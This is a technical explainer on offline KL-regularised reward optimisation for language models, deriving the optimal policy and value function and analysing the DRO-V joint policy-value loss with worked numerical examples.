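# Learning a policy and a value function together for offline KL-regularised reward optimisation

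## What is being optimised, and why does the best policy come with a value function?

Offline KL-regularised reward optimisation improves a language model using a fixed collection of prompts, responses and scores. It is used in the last stage of training, often called alignment or post-training. By then the model can write fluent text and follow instructions, and the developer wants to shift it towards responses that people or automatic checkers rate highly. In the best-known method for this stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes new responses throughout training and a scoring model grades them. An offline method learns only from existing responses and scores.

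Most of this work shares an objective for which the best possible model has an exact formula. The formula contains one unknown number for each prompt, which nobody can compute directly. One family of methods therefore trains a second network, a value function, to predict this number while the language model trains.

### The data

A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is the complete text the model sends back. The reward r(x,y) is a number that scores the response. The policy π is the language model seen as a probability distribution, so π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model taken before this stage of training, usually after it has learned from example answers.

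Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) give the standard example of the data in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*. A user asks a chatbot something, reads the single response, and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. The resulting record has one prompt, one response and one reward, which is 1 for thumbs up and 0 for thumbs down. They call a dataset of such records single-trajectory data. The more common alternative is preference data, where each record holds two responses to the same prompt and a human judgement about which is better.

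Richemond and colleagues argue that single-trajectory data is cheaper and far more plentiful than paired comparisons, because users produce it through ordinary use while comparisons usually come from paid raters. They add that comparisons get harder to make as models improve, because both responses are good. The argument is reasonable, but their experiments do not test it on feedback from real users. They use UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored responses, with the scores rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

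"Offline" means that training uses a fixed set of records, with no new responses from the current policy. The recorded responses come from some behaviour policy μ, which could be an older model or a mixture of several, and the developer often does not know which. Offline training removes the need to generate text during training and to use importance weights, the correction factors that reweight old responses as if the current policy had produced them. These weights can vary enormously between responses.

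### The objective

If reward were all that counted, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response to each prompt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even with a perfect reward function, because any probability on the second-best text lowers the expected reward. A more practical problem, noted in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), is that a learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from its starting point may be optimising meaningless scores.

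The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = (average of r(x,y) over responses y drawn from π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and the full objective averages this over prompts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

with natural logarithms. The logarithm inside the sum is the log-ratio, the amount by which training has changed a response's log-probability, and the KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the responses the policy itself writes. It is zero when the two policies agree, positive when they differ, and infinite if π gives any probability to a response that the reference can never produce. The regularisation strength τ is a positive number that sets the price of divergence in units of reward. Many papers, Rafailov and colleagues' included, write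 β for it.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, report that some recent methods for problems with checkable answers omit the KL penalty to allow larger shifts in the policy, while other work finds that a well-designed KL term helps both performance and stability. Methods that learn a value function jointly with the policy can't really drop the penalty, because the equation they fit is derived from it and no longer contains the policy when τ = 0.

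### Deriving the best policy

Each prompt contributes its own term to the objective, so it is enough to solve for one prompt at a time, and x can drop out of the notation for a moment. Assume that rewards are bounded and that π may be any probability distribution over the responses the reference can produce. Written as a single sum, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

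The reward r(y) equals τ log exp(r(y)/τ), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −τ Σ_y π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ))]

This looks like a KL divergence with a minus sign in front. The trouble is that the denominator is not a probability distribution, since it does not generally sum to one. It sums to

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ)

which is the partition function, the average of exp(r/τ) over the reference policy's responses. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

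π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

Replacing the denominator in J with Z · π*(y) and pulling Z out of the logarithm leaves

J(π) = τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term τ log Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π* (Gibbs' inequality). So π* is the unique best policy, and τ log Z is the score it achieves. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) prove it this way. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the last identity as a lemma that holds for every policy, so any policy falls short of the maximum by exactly τ times its KL divergence from π*.

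In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from there onwards. Here the situation is the prompt, and

V*(x) = τ log Z(x)

is the best reward attainable on that prompt after paying the KL charge. That is why the normalising constant in the formula for π* deserves to be called a value.

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the optimality condition on which the joint methods rest:

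r(x,y) − V*(x) = τ log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Responses that score above V*(x) gain probability relative to the reference policy, and those that score below it lose probability. Zhang shows that V* equals the reference policy's mean reward plus τ · KL(π_ref ‖ π*). It is therefore at least as high as the mean, so a response that scores slightly better than average can still lose probability.

*EXACT* (2026) gives a different derivation that makes it clearer why the value function has to appear. It maximises J with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero shows that r − τ log(π/π_ref) must be the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would improve the objective. The common value is V*. It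 is in effect the rate at which the objective would improve if the prompt had more probability to distribute, and it arises because the total is fixed at one.

Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt does not change how the responses rank. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays the same, and the definition of Z shows that V* rises by exactly that constant. So the value function captures the overall level of a prompt's rewards, and the policy captures the differences between responses. Methods for paired data avoid V* by subtracting one response's condition from the other's, which cancels it. This requires two responses to the same prompt, so it does not work for a single response with a thumbs up.

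The condition also suits offline data, because it holds separately for every response, whoever wrote it. The objective is less suited because it is an average over text that the trained policy would write, and the dataset contains none of that text. For any record, a method can compute the residual, r − V − τ times the log-ratio, which is the difference between the two sides of the condition. It can then adjust the policy and the value function to shrink the squared residual.

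The argument assumes that π can be any distribution. In practice, π is a network with a fixed architecture, and Korbak and colleagues warn that such a network may be unable to represent π*. If it can't, no setting of its weights makes every residual zero, and Zhang notes that fitting the condition by least squares can then give a different policy from maximising J directly.

### A two-response example

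Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. Response A has reward 1, response B has reward 0, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and τ = 1. Then

Z = 0.5 · e¹ + 0.5 · e⁰ = 1.859

V* = log 1.859 = 0.620

π*(A) = 0.5 · 2.718 / 1.859 = 0.731, and π*(B) = 0.269

For A, the reward minus the value is 1 − 0.620 = 0.380, and the log-ratio is log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380. For B, the reward minus the value is −0.620, and the log-ratio is log(0.269/0.5) = −0.620. Both residuals are zero, as they should be.

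V* is also the highest achievable score. The policy π* has an average reward of 0.731 and a KL penalty of 0.111, so it scores 0.620. The unchanged reference has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so it scores 0.5. Always answering with A gets the full reward of 1, but the penalty is log 2 = 0.693, so it scores 0.307, which is worse than not training at all.

Changing τ moves the answer between two extremes:

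| τ | V* | Probability of A under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.931 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.525 |

When τ is large, divergence is penalised heavily, so the best policy stays close to the reference policy and V* approaches the reference policy's mean reward, which is 0.5 here. Expanding the exponential in Z shows that V* is then approximately the mean reward plus 1/(2τ) times the variance of the reward. At τ = 10 that gives 0.5 + 0.25/20 = 0.5125, which agrees with the table to within rounding.

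When τ is small, the penalty for diverging from the reference is small, and V* approaches r_max, the highest reward among responses the reference can produce. Let p be the probability that the reference produces a response with reward r_max. The sum Z is at least p · exp(r_max/τ) and at most exp(r_max/τ), so V* lies between r_max + τ log p and r_max, and the gap between these bounds closes as τ goes to zero. Song and Zhu (2026) show in *Potential emergence in LLM agents* that if several responses tie for the highest reward, the limiting policy divides its probability among them in proportion to their probabilities under the reference.

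How small τ has to be depends on how rare the good responses are. With rewards of 0 and 1, Matrenok and colleagues' formula for the partition function reduces to Z = 1 − p + p · exp(1/τ), where p is the reference policy's success rate on the prompt. If the reference policy succeeds once in a million attempts, V* is about 0.0000017 at τ = 1, so the good response barely affects V*. At τ = 0.01, V* is about 0.86.

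By the same formula with τ = 1, V* for ordinary prompts is 0.159 when the reference earns a thumbs up 10% of the time, 0.620 at 50% and 0.935 at 90%. A thumbs up is therefore much stronger grounds for raising a response's probability on the 10% prompt than on the 90% prompt, and a method that used the same constant in place of V* for both would be wrong on at least one of them.

Song and Zhu tested whether a trained model ends up near this formula, using a setting small enough to measure. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to choose its next step from a short menu, with 8 predefined states in a safety-testing task and 12 in a physics-reasoning task, and estimated the probability of each choice by repeated sampling. The closed form predicted how training would change those probabilities, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89 between prediction and measurement. For these predictions they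 had to fit an effective regularisation strength for each task, which came out at 3.04 and 3.45 times the nominal one. The model had therefore moved less than the ideal optimum would have, which they attributed to the finite number of updates. This is decent evidence for the exponential form, but because the training was online and the menus were tiny, it is little evidence of how well offline methods reach that form.

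### Where the formula comes from

These ideas predate their application to language models. Richemond and colleagues trace the use of τ log Z as a value function to soft, or maximum-entropy, reinforcement learning, citing work by Ziebart and colleagues (2008), Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) and Schulman and colleagues (2018). In soft reinforcement learning, an agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The KL penalty is equivalent to this bonus, up to a constant, when the reference policy is uniform. "Soft" refers to the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which behaves like a smoothed maximum.

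Korbak and colleagues prefer to read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/τ) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. The term "partition function" comes from statistical physics, where τ would be a temperature and the negative reward would be an energy.

### Why Z cannot be summed

Z took one line of arithmetic in the two-response example, but a real language model can produce far more than two responses. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens to illustrate how small the probability of any particular sentence is. With that vocabulary, there are 32,000⁹, or about 3.5 × 10⁴⁰, different nine-token texts. Computing Z exactly requires the reference probability and reward of every one of these texts and of every longer text.

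Averaging exp(r/τ) over a sample of reference responses gives an estimate of Z, but Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating Z still takes a lot of computation, and a small τ lets a few rare, high-scoring responses dominate the average. The estimate also needs a reward for each sampled response. With thumbs-up data, there may be no reward function, only one user's click on one response, and the prompt may never appear in the data again.

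Each record in the dataset includes the reward, and we can compute the log-probability of the recorded response exactly under both the policy and the reference policy. The only term missing from the optimality condition is V*(x), a single number that depends only on the prompt. A second network can learn to predict it.

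## How can one squared error train both functions?

Richemond and colleagues turn the optimality condition into a training method called Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO). For any policy π and any value function V, write δ for the residual of a record:

δ(x,y) = r(x,y) − V(x) − τ log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

and the DRO loss is half its mean square:

L(π, V) = ½ · (average of δ(x,y)² over prompts x and over responses y drawn from μ)

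The ½ is there only to cancel a 2 when the loss is differentiated. Training lowers L by changing π and V together. The loss does not contain the partition function Z, and no term forces V to equal τ log Z. Still, only one pair of functions brings the loss to zero if the data cover enough responses, so V is not arbitrary.

V takes only the prompt as input. If it also took the response, it could learn to predict the reward, and every residual would be zero without any change to the policy.

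### Why only one pair reaches zero

The loss is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. At π = π* and V = V*, the optimality condition makes every residual zero, so the loss is zero and this pair is a global minimum.

Now suppose that some other pair, π̃ and Ṽ, also brings the loss to zero. An average of squares is zero only when every square that carries any weight is zero, so the residual vanishes for every response that μ can produce. Richemond and colleagues assume that μ and π_ref have the same support, which means that they can produce exactly the same responses. For every response the reference can produce, then,

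π̃(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ) · exp(−Ṽ(x)/τ)

At this point Ṽ(x) could still be any number. To find it, we sum both sides over all responses. The left side sums to 1 because π̃ is a probability distribution, and the right side sums to Z(x) · exp(−Ṽ(x)/τ). This gives exp(Ṽ(x)/τ) = Z(x), so Ṽ(x) = τ log Z(x) = V*(x). Putting this back into the formula gives π̃ = π*.

The proof requires the policy's probabilities to sum to one. Otherwise, raising V* by any constant c and multiplying every probability in π* by exp(−c/τ) would leave all the residuals at zero. A language model meets this requirement because its last layer is a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each possible next token and divides by the total. If V is too high by c, the policy can't lower all its probabilities to compensate, so some residuals remain nonzero.

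The proof puts no condition on how often μ produces each response and never uses the probabilities μ(y|x), so DRO needs no importance weights.

The theorem is about the average over μ, but a developer has only a finite sample from it. The reference's softmax gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, and no dataset contains them all. In the most extreme case, the dataset has one record per prompt. Setting V(x) to the recorded reward and leaving π equal to π_ref then gives a loss of exactly zero on the data, and the policy has learned nothing. The value network has to generalise, which works against this solution. If it predicts similar values for similar prompts, it can't match each individual reward, and the policy has to fit the remaining differences. The problem is somewhat less severe in the experiments by Richemond and colleagues, because several records in UltraFeedback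 can share a prompt.

### The two gradients

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, φ for the value network's, and ℓ for the log-ratio. The derivative of ½δ² is δ times the derivative of δ. The reward and the reference policy depend on neither set of parameters, so the residual changes only through V_φ, which has a coefficient of −1, and through log π_θ, which has a coefficient of −τ. This gives

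∇_φ L = −(average of δ · ∇_φ V_φ(x))

∇_θ L = −τ · (average of δ · ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x))

When a response scores higher than the two functions jointly predict, its residual is positive, and gradient descent raises both the value of the prompt and the log-probability of the response. Both changes shrink the residual. When the residual is negative, gradient descent lowers both quantities.

**The value gradient is ordinary regression.** With the policy held still, the residual is a target, r − τℓ, minus the network's prediction V(x). The prediction that minimises the mean squared error is the mean of the targets, so the fitted value is

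V^π(x) = average of [r(x,y) − τℓ] over responses y drawn from μ

If a response has a reward of 1 and training has made it 1.4 times as likely as it was under the reference, its target at τ = 1 is 1 − log 1.4 = 0.664. If the responses came from the current policy, V^π(x) would equal that policy's score on the objective, which is its average reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the reference.

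The target does not include the value network's output, so a bad prediction does not distort its own target. But the target changes whenever the policy does, so the value network must keep adjusting to it. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) proposes replacing the value network with an estimate computed from the data, and presents this as simpler and more stable.

**The policy gradient has two parts.** Since the gradient of ℓ² is 2ℓ · ∇_θ log π_θ, the policy gradient can be written as

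∇_θ L = −τ · (average of [(r − V) · ∇_θ log π_θ − (τ/2) · ∇_θ ℓ²])

The term with r − V raises the log-probability of responses that score above the value and lowers it for those that score below. On its own, it would do this indefinitely, but the other term penalises the squared log-ratio, which pulls each response back towards its reference probability. The two effects balance when ℓ = (r − V)/τ, which is again the optimality condition.

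This resembles a standard policy-gradient method, in which the model writes its own responses and the update multiplies ∇ log π by the reward minus a baseline. There, the baseline only reduces noise, because ∇ log π averages to zero over a policy's own responses, and so subtracting any number that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected update unchanged. Richemond and colleagues point out that this does not hold for offline data. The responses come from μ, so the average of ∇ log π over them is generally not zero, and an error in V changes the direction in which the policy moves.

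The penalty also differs from the usual KL penalty. If μ were equal to π, the average gradient of ½ℓ² would be exactly the gradient of the KL divergence. With offline data the two gradients differ, because the KL divergence weights each response by its probability under π, while the squared penalty weights it by its frequency in the data. Suppose a response is common in the dataset but now has almost no probability under the policy. It adds very little to the KL divergence, but the DRO loss includes the square of its large negative log-ratio every time the record appears in training.

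A unique minimum would be of little use if gradient descent got stuck somewhere else. In the idealised case where the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, this can't happen at any finite setting of the scores. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of response k is

−τ · [μ(k) · δ(k) − π(k) · (average of δ over μ)]

When V equals the fitted value, the average residual is zero, so the second term disappears. The derivative is then zero for every k only if the residual is zero for every response in the support of μ. With full coverage, both gradients are zero only at (π*, V*). A neural network uses the same parameters for all responses, so it may have other points where both gradients are zero.

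### The DRO-V training loop

Richemond and colleagues use DRO as the name for the general approach of enforcing the optimality condition, and DRO-V for the algorithm that does it with a learned value function. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, and the value network is separate from it. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Pick a batch of records (x, y, r) at random. The experiments used 32 at a time.
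2. Compute the log-probability of each recorded response under the policy and under the reference, and subtract to get ℓ.
3. Compute V(x) for each prompt, and from it the residual δ = r − V(x) − τℓ.
4. Move the policy parameters in the direction of the batch average of δ · ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x).
5. Move the value parameters in the direction of the batch average of δ · ∇_φ V_φ(x).

A language model can score an existing response in a single pass because all the tokens are known, whereas writing a new response takes one pass per token. A developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once, before training starts. After training, the developer keeps only the policy.

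Step 4 leaves out the factor τ in the policy gradient. Richemond and colleagues multiply the policy update by 1/τ, which they found worked better. They hypothesise that the loss is ill-conditioned, meaning that it is much more sensitive to some parameters than to others. At the level of the two networks' outputs, the residual changes by 1 when V changes by 1, but only by τ when the log-ratio changes by 1, so the curvature of the loss is 1 with respect to V and τ² with respect to the log-ratio. After rescaling, the same residual multiplies both gradients.

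It is less clear how much the rescaling could have contributed in the experiments. It has no effect at the default τ = 1. At other settings, the AdaFactor optimiser divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which should cancel most of a constant factor.

The rescaling also exposes a discrepancy in the paper. Dividing the two-part form of the policy gradient by τ gives

(1/τ) · ∇_θ L = −(average of [(r − V) · ∇_θ log π_θ − (τ/2) · ∇_θ ℓ²])

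so the coefficient of the penalty is still τ/2. The pseudocode for DRO-V, Algorithm 1, prints ½. The two agree only at τ = 1. At τ = 5 the printed penalty is five times too weak, and at τ = 0.1 it is ten times too strong.

The on-policy case gives an independent check on the coefficient τ/2. When μ = π, the correctly rescaled update is the gradient of average reward minus τ times the KL divergence, which is the original objective. With ½ in place of τ/2, the τ in front of the KL divergence would disappear. Thinking Machines' *DRO*, a documentation page for the company's model-training service, also gives the coefficient as half the regularisation strength. Unlike DRO-V, the implementation it describes penalises departures from the policy that sampled the data instead of a separate reference, squares the log-ratio of each token instead of the whole response, and leaves the user to supply the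 reward-minus-value term.

Copying the printed pseudocode could give badly wrong results. In the two-response example with τ = 5, the best policy gives response A a probability of 0.550. If the data contain both responses equally often and the value is refitted before every policy step, the printed update never settles and pushes the probability of A towards 1. As B becomes less likely, its strongly negative log-ratio, multiplied by 5 in the value target, drives the value up. The higher value makes B look even worse, and the printed penalty is too weak to stop this. The error is probably confined to the pseudocode, because the gradient in the main text has the right factor and the model that Richemond and colleagues trained at τ = 5 clearly beat the reference policy.

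### The two-response example, step by step

The same example, with τ = 1, shows how a regression that takes only ordinary averages can produce the logarithm of an average of exponentials. The earlier calculation gave π*(A) = 0.731 and V* = 0.620.

Suppose the dataset contains A and B equally often. The policy starts equal to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the regression targets are the rewards, 1 and 0. The fitted value is their mean, 0.5. The residuals are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the first policy update makes A more likely and B less likely.

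The policy here has one adjustable number, z = log[π(A)/π(B)], which starts at 0. If the value is refitted exactly before each step, the residuals are (1 − z)/2 for A and −(1 − z)/2 for B. The derivative of log π(A) with respect to z is 1 − π(A), and the derivative of log π(B) is −π(A). Averaging the product of residual and derivative over the two responses gives (1 − z)/4, so with a step size of 1, each update moves z a quarter of the remaining distance to 1.

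| Policy updates | Probability of A | Fitted value | Residual for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.508 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.524 | 0.281 |
| 5 | 0.682 | 0.571 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.730 | 0.619 | 0.002 |
| Limit | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0 |

The fitted value rises from the mean reward to log Z, although no step computes exp(r/τ). The exponential comes from the policy's softmax. Training stops when z, the difference between the two log-probabilities, equals the difference in rewards divided by τ. That difference is 1 here, and the softmax turns it into a probability ratio of e, as the formula for π* requires.

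The result then affects the value network through the log-ratios. At the optimum, the log-ratios are 0.380 for A and −0.620 for B, which average −0.120. The average is negative because A gains as much probability as B loses, but the same change in probability moves B's log-ratio further. Subtracting this average from the mean reward gives 0.5 + 0.120 = 0.620, which is now also the regression target for both A and B.

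Once all the targets for a prompt are equal, how often each response appears in the data doesn't affect the optimum, but lopsided data can still slow training considerably. Suppose nine records in ten contain A. The fitted value then starts at 0.9, the average reward in the dataset, and has to fall to 0.620 instead of rising to it. Each update closes 9% of the remaining distance instead of 25%, because the pull on z is proportional to μ(A) · μ(B), which is 0.09 here and was 0.25 before. The policy needs 31 updates to get as close to the optimum as it previously got in 10.

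DRO-V takes one gradient step on the value network per batch instead of refitting it exactly, so its value lags behind the numbers in the table. The lag affects the average policy update only once the policy has moved away from the source of the data, which it has not yet done at the start of the balanced run.

### Earlier versions of the same loss

Richemond and colleagues were not the first to train a policy and a value function on this squared residual. Trust-PCL, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Nachum and colleagues published in 2018, minimises the square of

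−V(s₀) + (total reward along a trajectory) + α · (sum over steps of log[π_prior / π])

where s₀ is the starting state, π_prior is the reference policy, and α is the regularisation strength. If the starting state is the prompt, each step is a token and the reward arrives at the end, the sum of log-probability ratios over the steps becomes minus the log-ratio of the whole response, and this is the DRO residual with α in place of τ.

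Researchers working on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), models trained to produce objects with probability proportional to a given score, derived this loss in a different way. In their version, Relative Trajectory Balance, the model learns the normalising constant directly as a positive number Z. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two losses are the same up to a factor of α², with V = α log Z. The optimum is therefore the same whether the second function is described as a value or as the logarithm of a normalising constant.

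Deleu and colleagues also revisit a small test of whether the loss finds the right distribution. The starting model produces points in the plane from 25 equally weighted clusters, and the target weights them unequally. Relative Trajectory Balance recovered the target. In the original comparison, a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty appeared to miss some clusters, which the developers of Relative Trajectory Balance took as a weakness of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Deleu and colleagues traced the failure to a wrongly specified reward, and a corrected policy-gradient method matched the target just as well. The test supports the claim that minimising the squared residual leads to the right distribution when the policy is flexible enough, but not that it gets closer than a policy gradient would. The test also required learning only one normalising constant, whereas a language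 model needs a different one for every prompt.

*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion language models, which produce a text by refining it over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. The residual can't be computed exactly for these models, so the paper's method, TraFL, replaces the exact probability of the generation process with an approximate score for the whole sequence. The paper presents the exact balance condition as motivation and does not claim that the practical loss satisfies it. TraFL still learns a normalisation term for each prompt, but the uniqueness proof does not guarantee that this term is log Z, because the proof relies on exact probabilities that sum to one.

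## What goes wrong when the value is misestimated?

A value network always has some error, because it lags behind the policy and often has to predict a prompt's value from one or two records. If V is too low, training pulls the policy towards imitating the dataset. If V is too high, training pushes the policy away from the recorded responses and towards any other responses it can generate.

### Why a baseline is harmless on-policy but not offline

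When the policy writes its own responses, a baseline (the number subtracted from the reward) only reduces noise, as noted earlier, because

Σ_y π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇ log π = ∇π/π, and the last holds because the probabilities always sum to one. The exact condition, given in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), is that the baseline must be independent of the response once the prompt is known, so it can depend on the prompt and can even be random.

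With recorded responses, the sum becomes Σ μ(y) · ∇ log π(y). In the two-response example, where the policy has one parameter, z, the sum is μ(A) − π(A), which is zero only if A appears in the data exactly as often as the policy would generate it.

To find out what an error in V does, we can split the DRO policy update into the update with the correct value and a remainder:

average of δ · ∇ log π = average of (r − V* − τℓ) · ∇ log π + (V* − V) · (average of ∇ log π)

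The last average is the direction that makes the recorded responses more probable, whatever their rewards. Following it is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given texts. Underestimating the value therefore adds some supervised fine-tuning to every update, while overestimating it adds a push away from the recorded responses, in both cases in proportion to the error.

The same cancellation explains why the squared log-ratio penalty matches the KL gradient only on-policy. Differentiating the KL divergence, Σ π(y) · ℓ(y), gives

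∇KL = Σ_y ∇π(y) · ℓ(y) + Σ_y π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ_y π(y) · ℓ(y) · ∇ log π(y)

because the second sum is zero. The gradient of the squared penalty has μ(y) in place of π(y) in the last sum, provided that the sampled responses count as fixed during differentiation.

The two-response example shows how these distortions fit together. Put the policy at its optimum, with A at 0.731 and τ = 1, and calculate the average upward push on z from the reward term, (r − V) · ∇ log π:

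| Baseline V | Push when the policy writes the responses | Push when the data are half A, half B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.197 | 0.134 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.250 |
| 0.620 | 0.197 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.366 |

With on-policy data, the gradient of the KL penalty at the optimal policy has magnitude 0.197 and cancels the gradient of the reward term for any baseline. With offline data, the gradient of the squared penalty has magnitude 0.278 and cancels the reward term's gradient only if the baseline V equals the optimal value, 0.620. Any other V moves the policy away from the optimum.

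Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study updates that multiply ∇ log π by a weight and by the reward minus a baseline, with or without a KL term in the reward. They prove that such an update leaves π* unchanged in only two cases. In the first, the weights are, up to a constant, full-response importance weights, whose variance typically grows exponentially with response length. In the second, the update includes the KL term and its baseline at π* equals V*.

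The KL route also needs deterministic transitions, where the text so far and the next token fully determine the next state, as in ordinary text generation. If the model acts in an environment that responds at random, the optimality condition holds only on average over the responses, and π* is generally no longer a stationary point even with the right baseline.

### How far a wrong value moves the policy

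Richemond and colleagues put a bound on the damage. Hold V fixed at some wrong function, and let π_V be the policy that minimises the DRO loss given that V. Richemond and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 1, that for every response

|log(π_V(y|x) / π*(y|x))| ≤ (2/τ) · max over y of |(V^{π_V}(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

V^{π_V} is the fitted value for π_V.

The proof starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's score. At the minimum this derivative is zero, so μ(y) · δ(y) equals π_V(y) times the average residual. The average residual is the fitted value minus V, which gives

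δ(y) = [π_V(y)/μ(y)] · (V^{π_V} − V)

The residuals therefore don't vanish, and they are larger on the responses that the policy favours more than the data do. Replacing r with V* + τ log(π*/π_ref) turns the equation into

τ log(π_V(y)/π*(y)) = V* − V − [π_V(y)/μ(y)] · (V^{π_V} − V)

The ratio π_V/μ averages to one over the data. Taking that average and subtracting it leaves

log(π_V(y)/π*(y)) = c + (1/τ) · (V^{π_V} − V) · (1 − π_V(y)/μ(y))

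where c is the same for every response. Let ε be the largest size that the last term reaches. If c were greater than ε, π_V would give every response more probability than π* does, which is impossible because both sum to one. By the same reasoning c can't be below −ε. Each log-probability is therefore off by at most 2ε.

In the two-response example, with A and B equally common in the data and τ = 1, solving the minimum condition numerically gives:

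| Fixed V | Probability of A | Largest error in a log-probability | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.522 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.657 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.620 (V*) | 0.731 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.792 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.923 | 1.24 | 1.48 |

At V = −10 the policy nearly copies the data, which are half A and half B. At V = 2 it gives A far more probability than is optimal under the objective. Large overestimates also make the result depend on where training starts. At V = 3 the loss has a second local minimum where A has only 10% probability, and a policy that started with A below about 32% would end up there, favouring B, the worse response.

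The bound is fairly tight here, but it can be very loose for real responses because the ratio π_V/μ is for the whole response. If the policy makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely than the behaviour policy did, the ratio is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. At τ = 1, an error of just 0.01 in V then allows the log-probabilities to be off by 2.9, which means the probabilities can be off by a factor of 18. A smaller τ loosens the bound further. The developer can't calculate the bound before training, because it depends on the policy that training produces. It is mainly useful for identifying when errors in V matter. They do no harm if the final policy matches the behaviour policy, but they can do a lot if the policy moves to responses that are rare in the data.

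Richemond and colleagues draw one practical consequence. A single constant can replace V(x) without loss if the optimal value is the same for every prompt. To see the cost when it isn't, take the earlier prompts on which the reference earns a thumbs up 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. Treat each prompt as having one good and one bad response, let the data follow the reference, and use 0.571, the average of the three optimal values, for all of them:

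| Reference success rate | V* | Best probability of the good response | Probability with V = 0.571 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.159 | 0.232 | 0.404 |
| 50% | 0.620 | 0.731 | 0.724 |
| 90% | 0.935 | 0.961 | 0.952 |

The damage is greatest on the hard prompt, where the constant is far too high. The KL penalty there is so large that training lowers the score on the objective from the reference policy's 0.1 to 0.086. On the easy prompt, the constant is too low by almost as much, but the policy scores only about 0.001 below the best possible.

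### When zero loss does not mean the right value

Proposition 1 takes the error in V as given. But joint training can reach a loss of exactly zero with a wrong value, and then no gradient remains to correct it. The two cases below are deductions from the loss, not experimental findings.

When each prompt has only one response, any policy fits the data perfectly if V(x) = r − τℓ for each record. For the unchanged policy, this means V(x) = r. Each prompt gives one equation and has one unknown value, so the data don't constrain the policy. A prompt with k different responses gives k equations, of which one determines the value and the other k − 1 constrain the policy.

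Learning then depends on how the value network generalises across prompts. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that reinforcement learning for language models would be close to impossible if every prompt were an entirely separate problem, and that it works because prompts such as "Please solve 2 + 3 = ?" and "Compute 2 + 3 = ?" are nearly the same problem.

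Suppose the dataset has a correct answer to one of these prompts, with reward 1, and a wrong answer to the other, with reward 0. A value network that gives both prompts the same value starts by predicting 0.5. The residuals are then 0.5 and −0.5, as when a single prompt has both responses, and the policy learns to prefer the correct answer. A network that memorises the two rewards removes this signal. The shared constant in the table above makes the opposite error by treating different prompts as alike. The value network has to tell hard prompts from easy ones without memorising each record's reward.

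**A response missing from the data.** Suppose the reference gives probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to three responses A, B and C. A has reward 1, B has reward 0, and C never appears in the data. With τ = 1 and V = 1, both residuals are zero if

π(A) = 0.4 · e⁰ = 0.400

π(B) = 0.4 · e⁻¹ = 0.147

The loss is zero, but the policy gives the remaining 0.453 of its probability to C, a response that nobody has scored. That is more than twice the probability the reference gave it.

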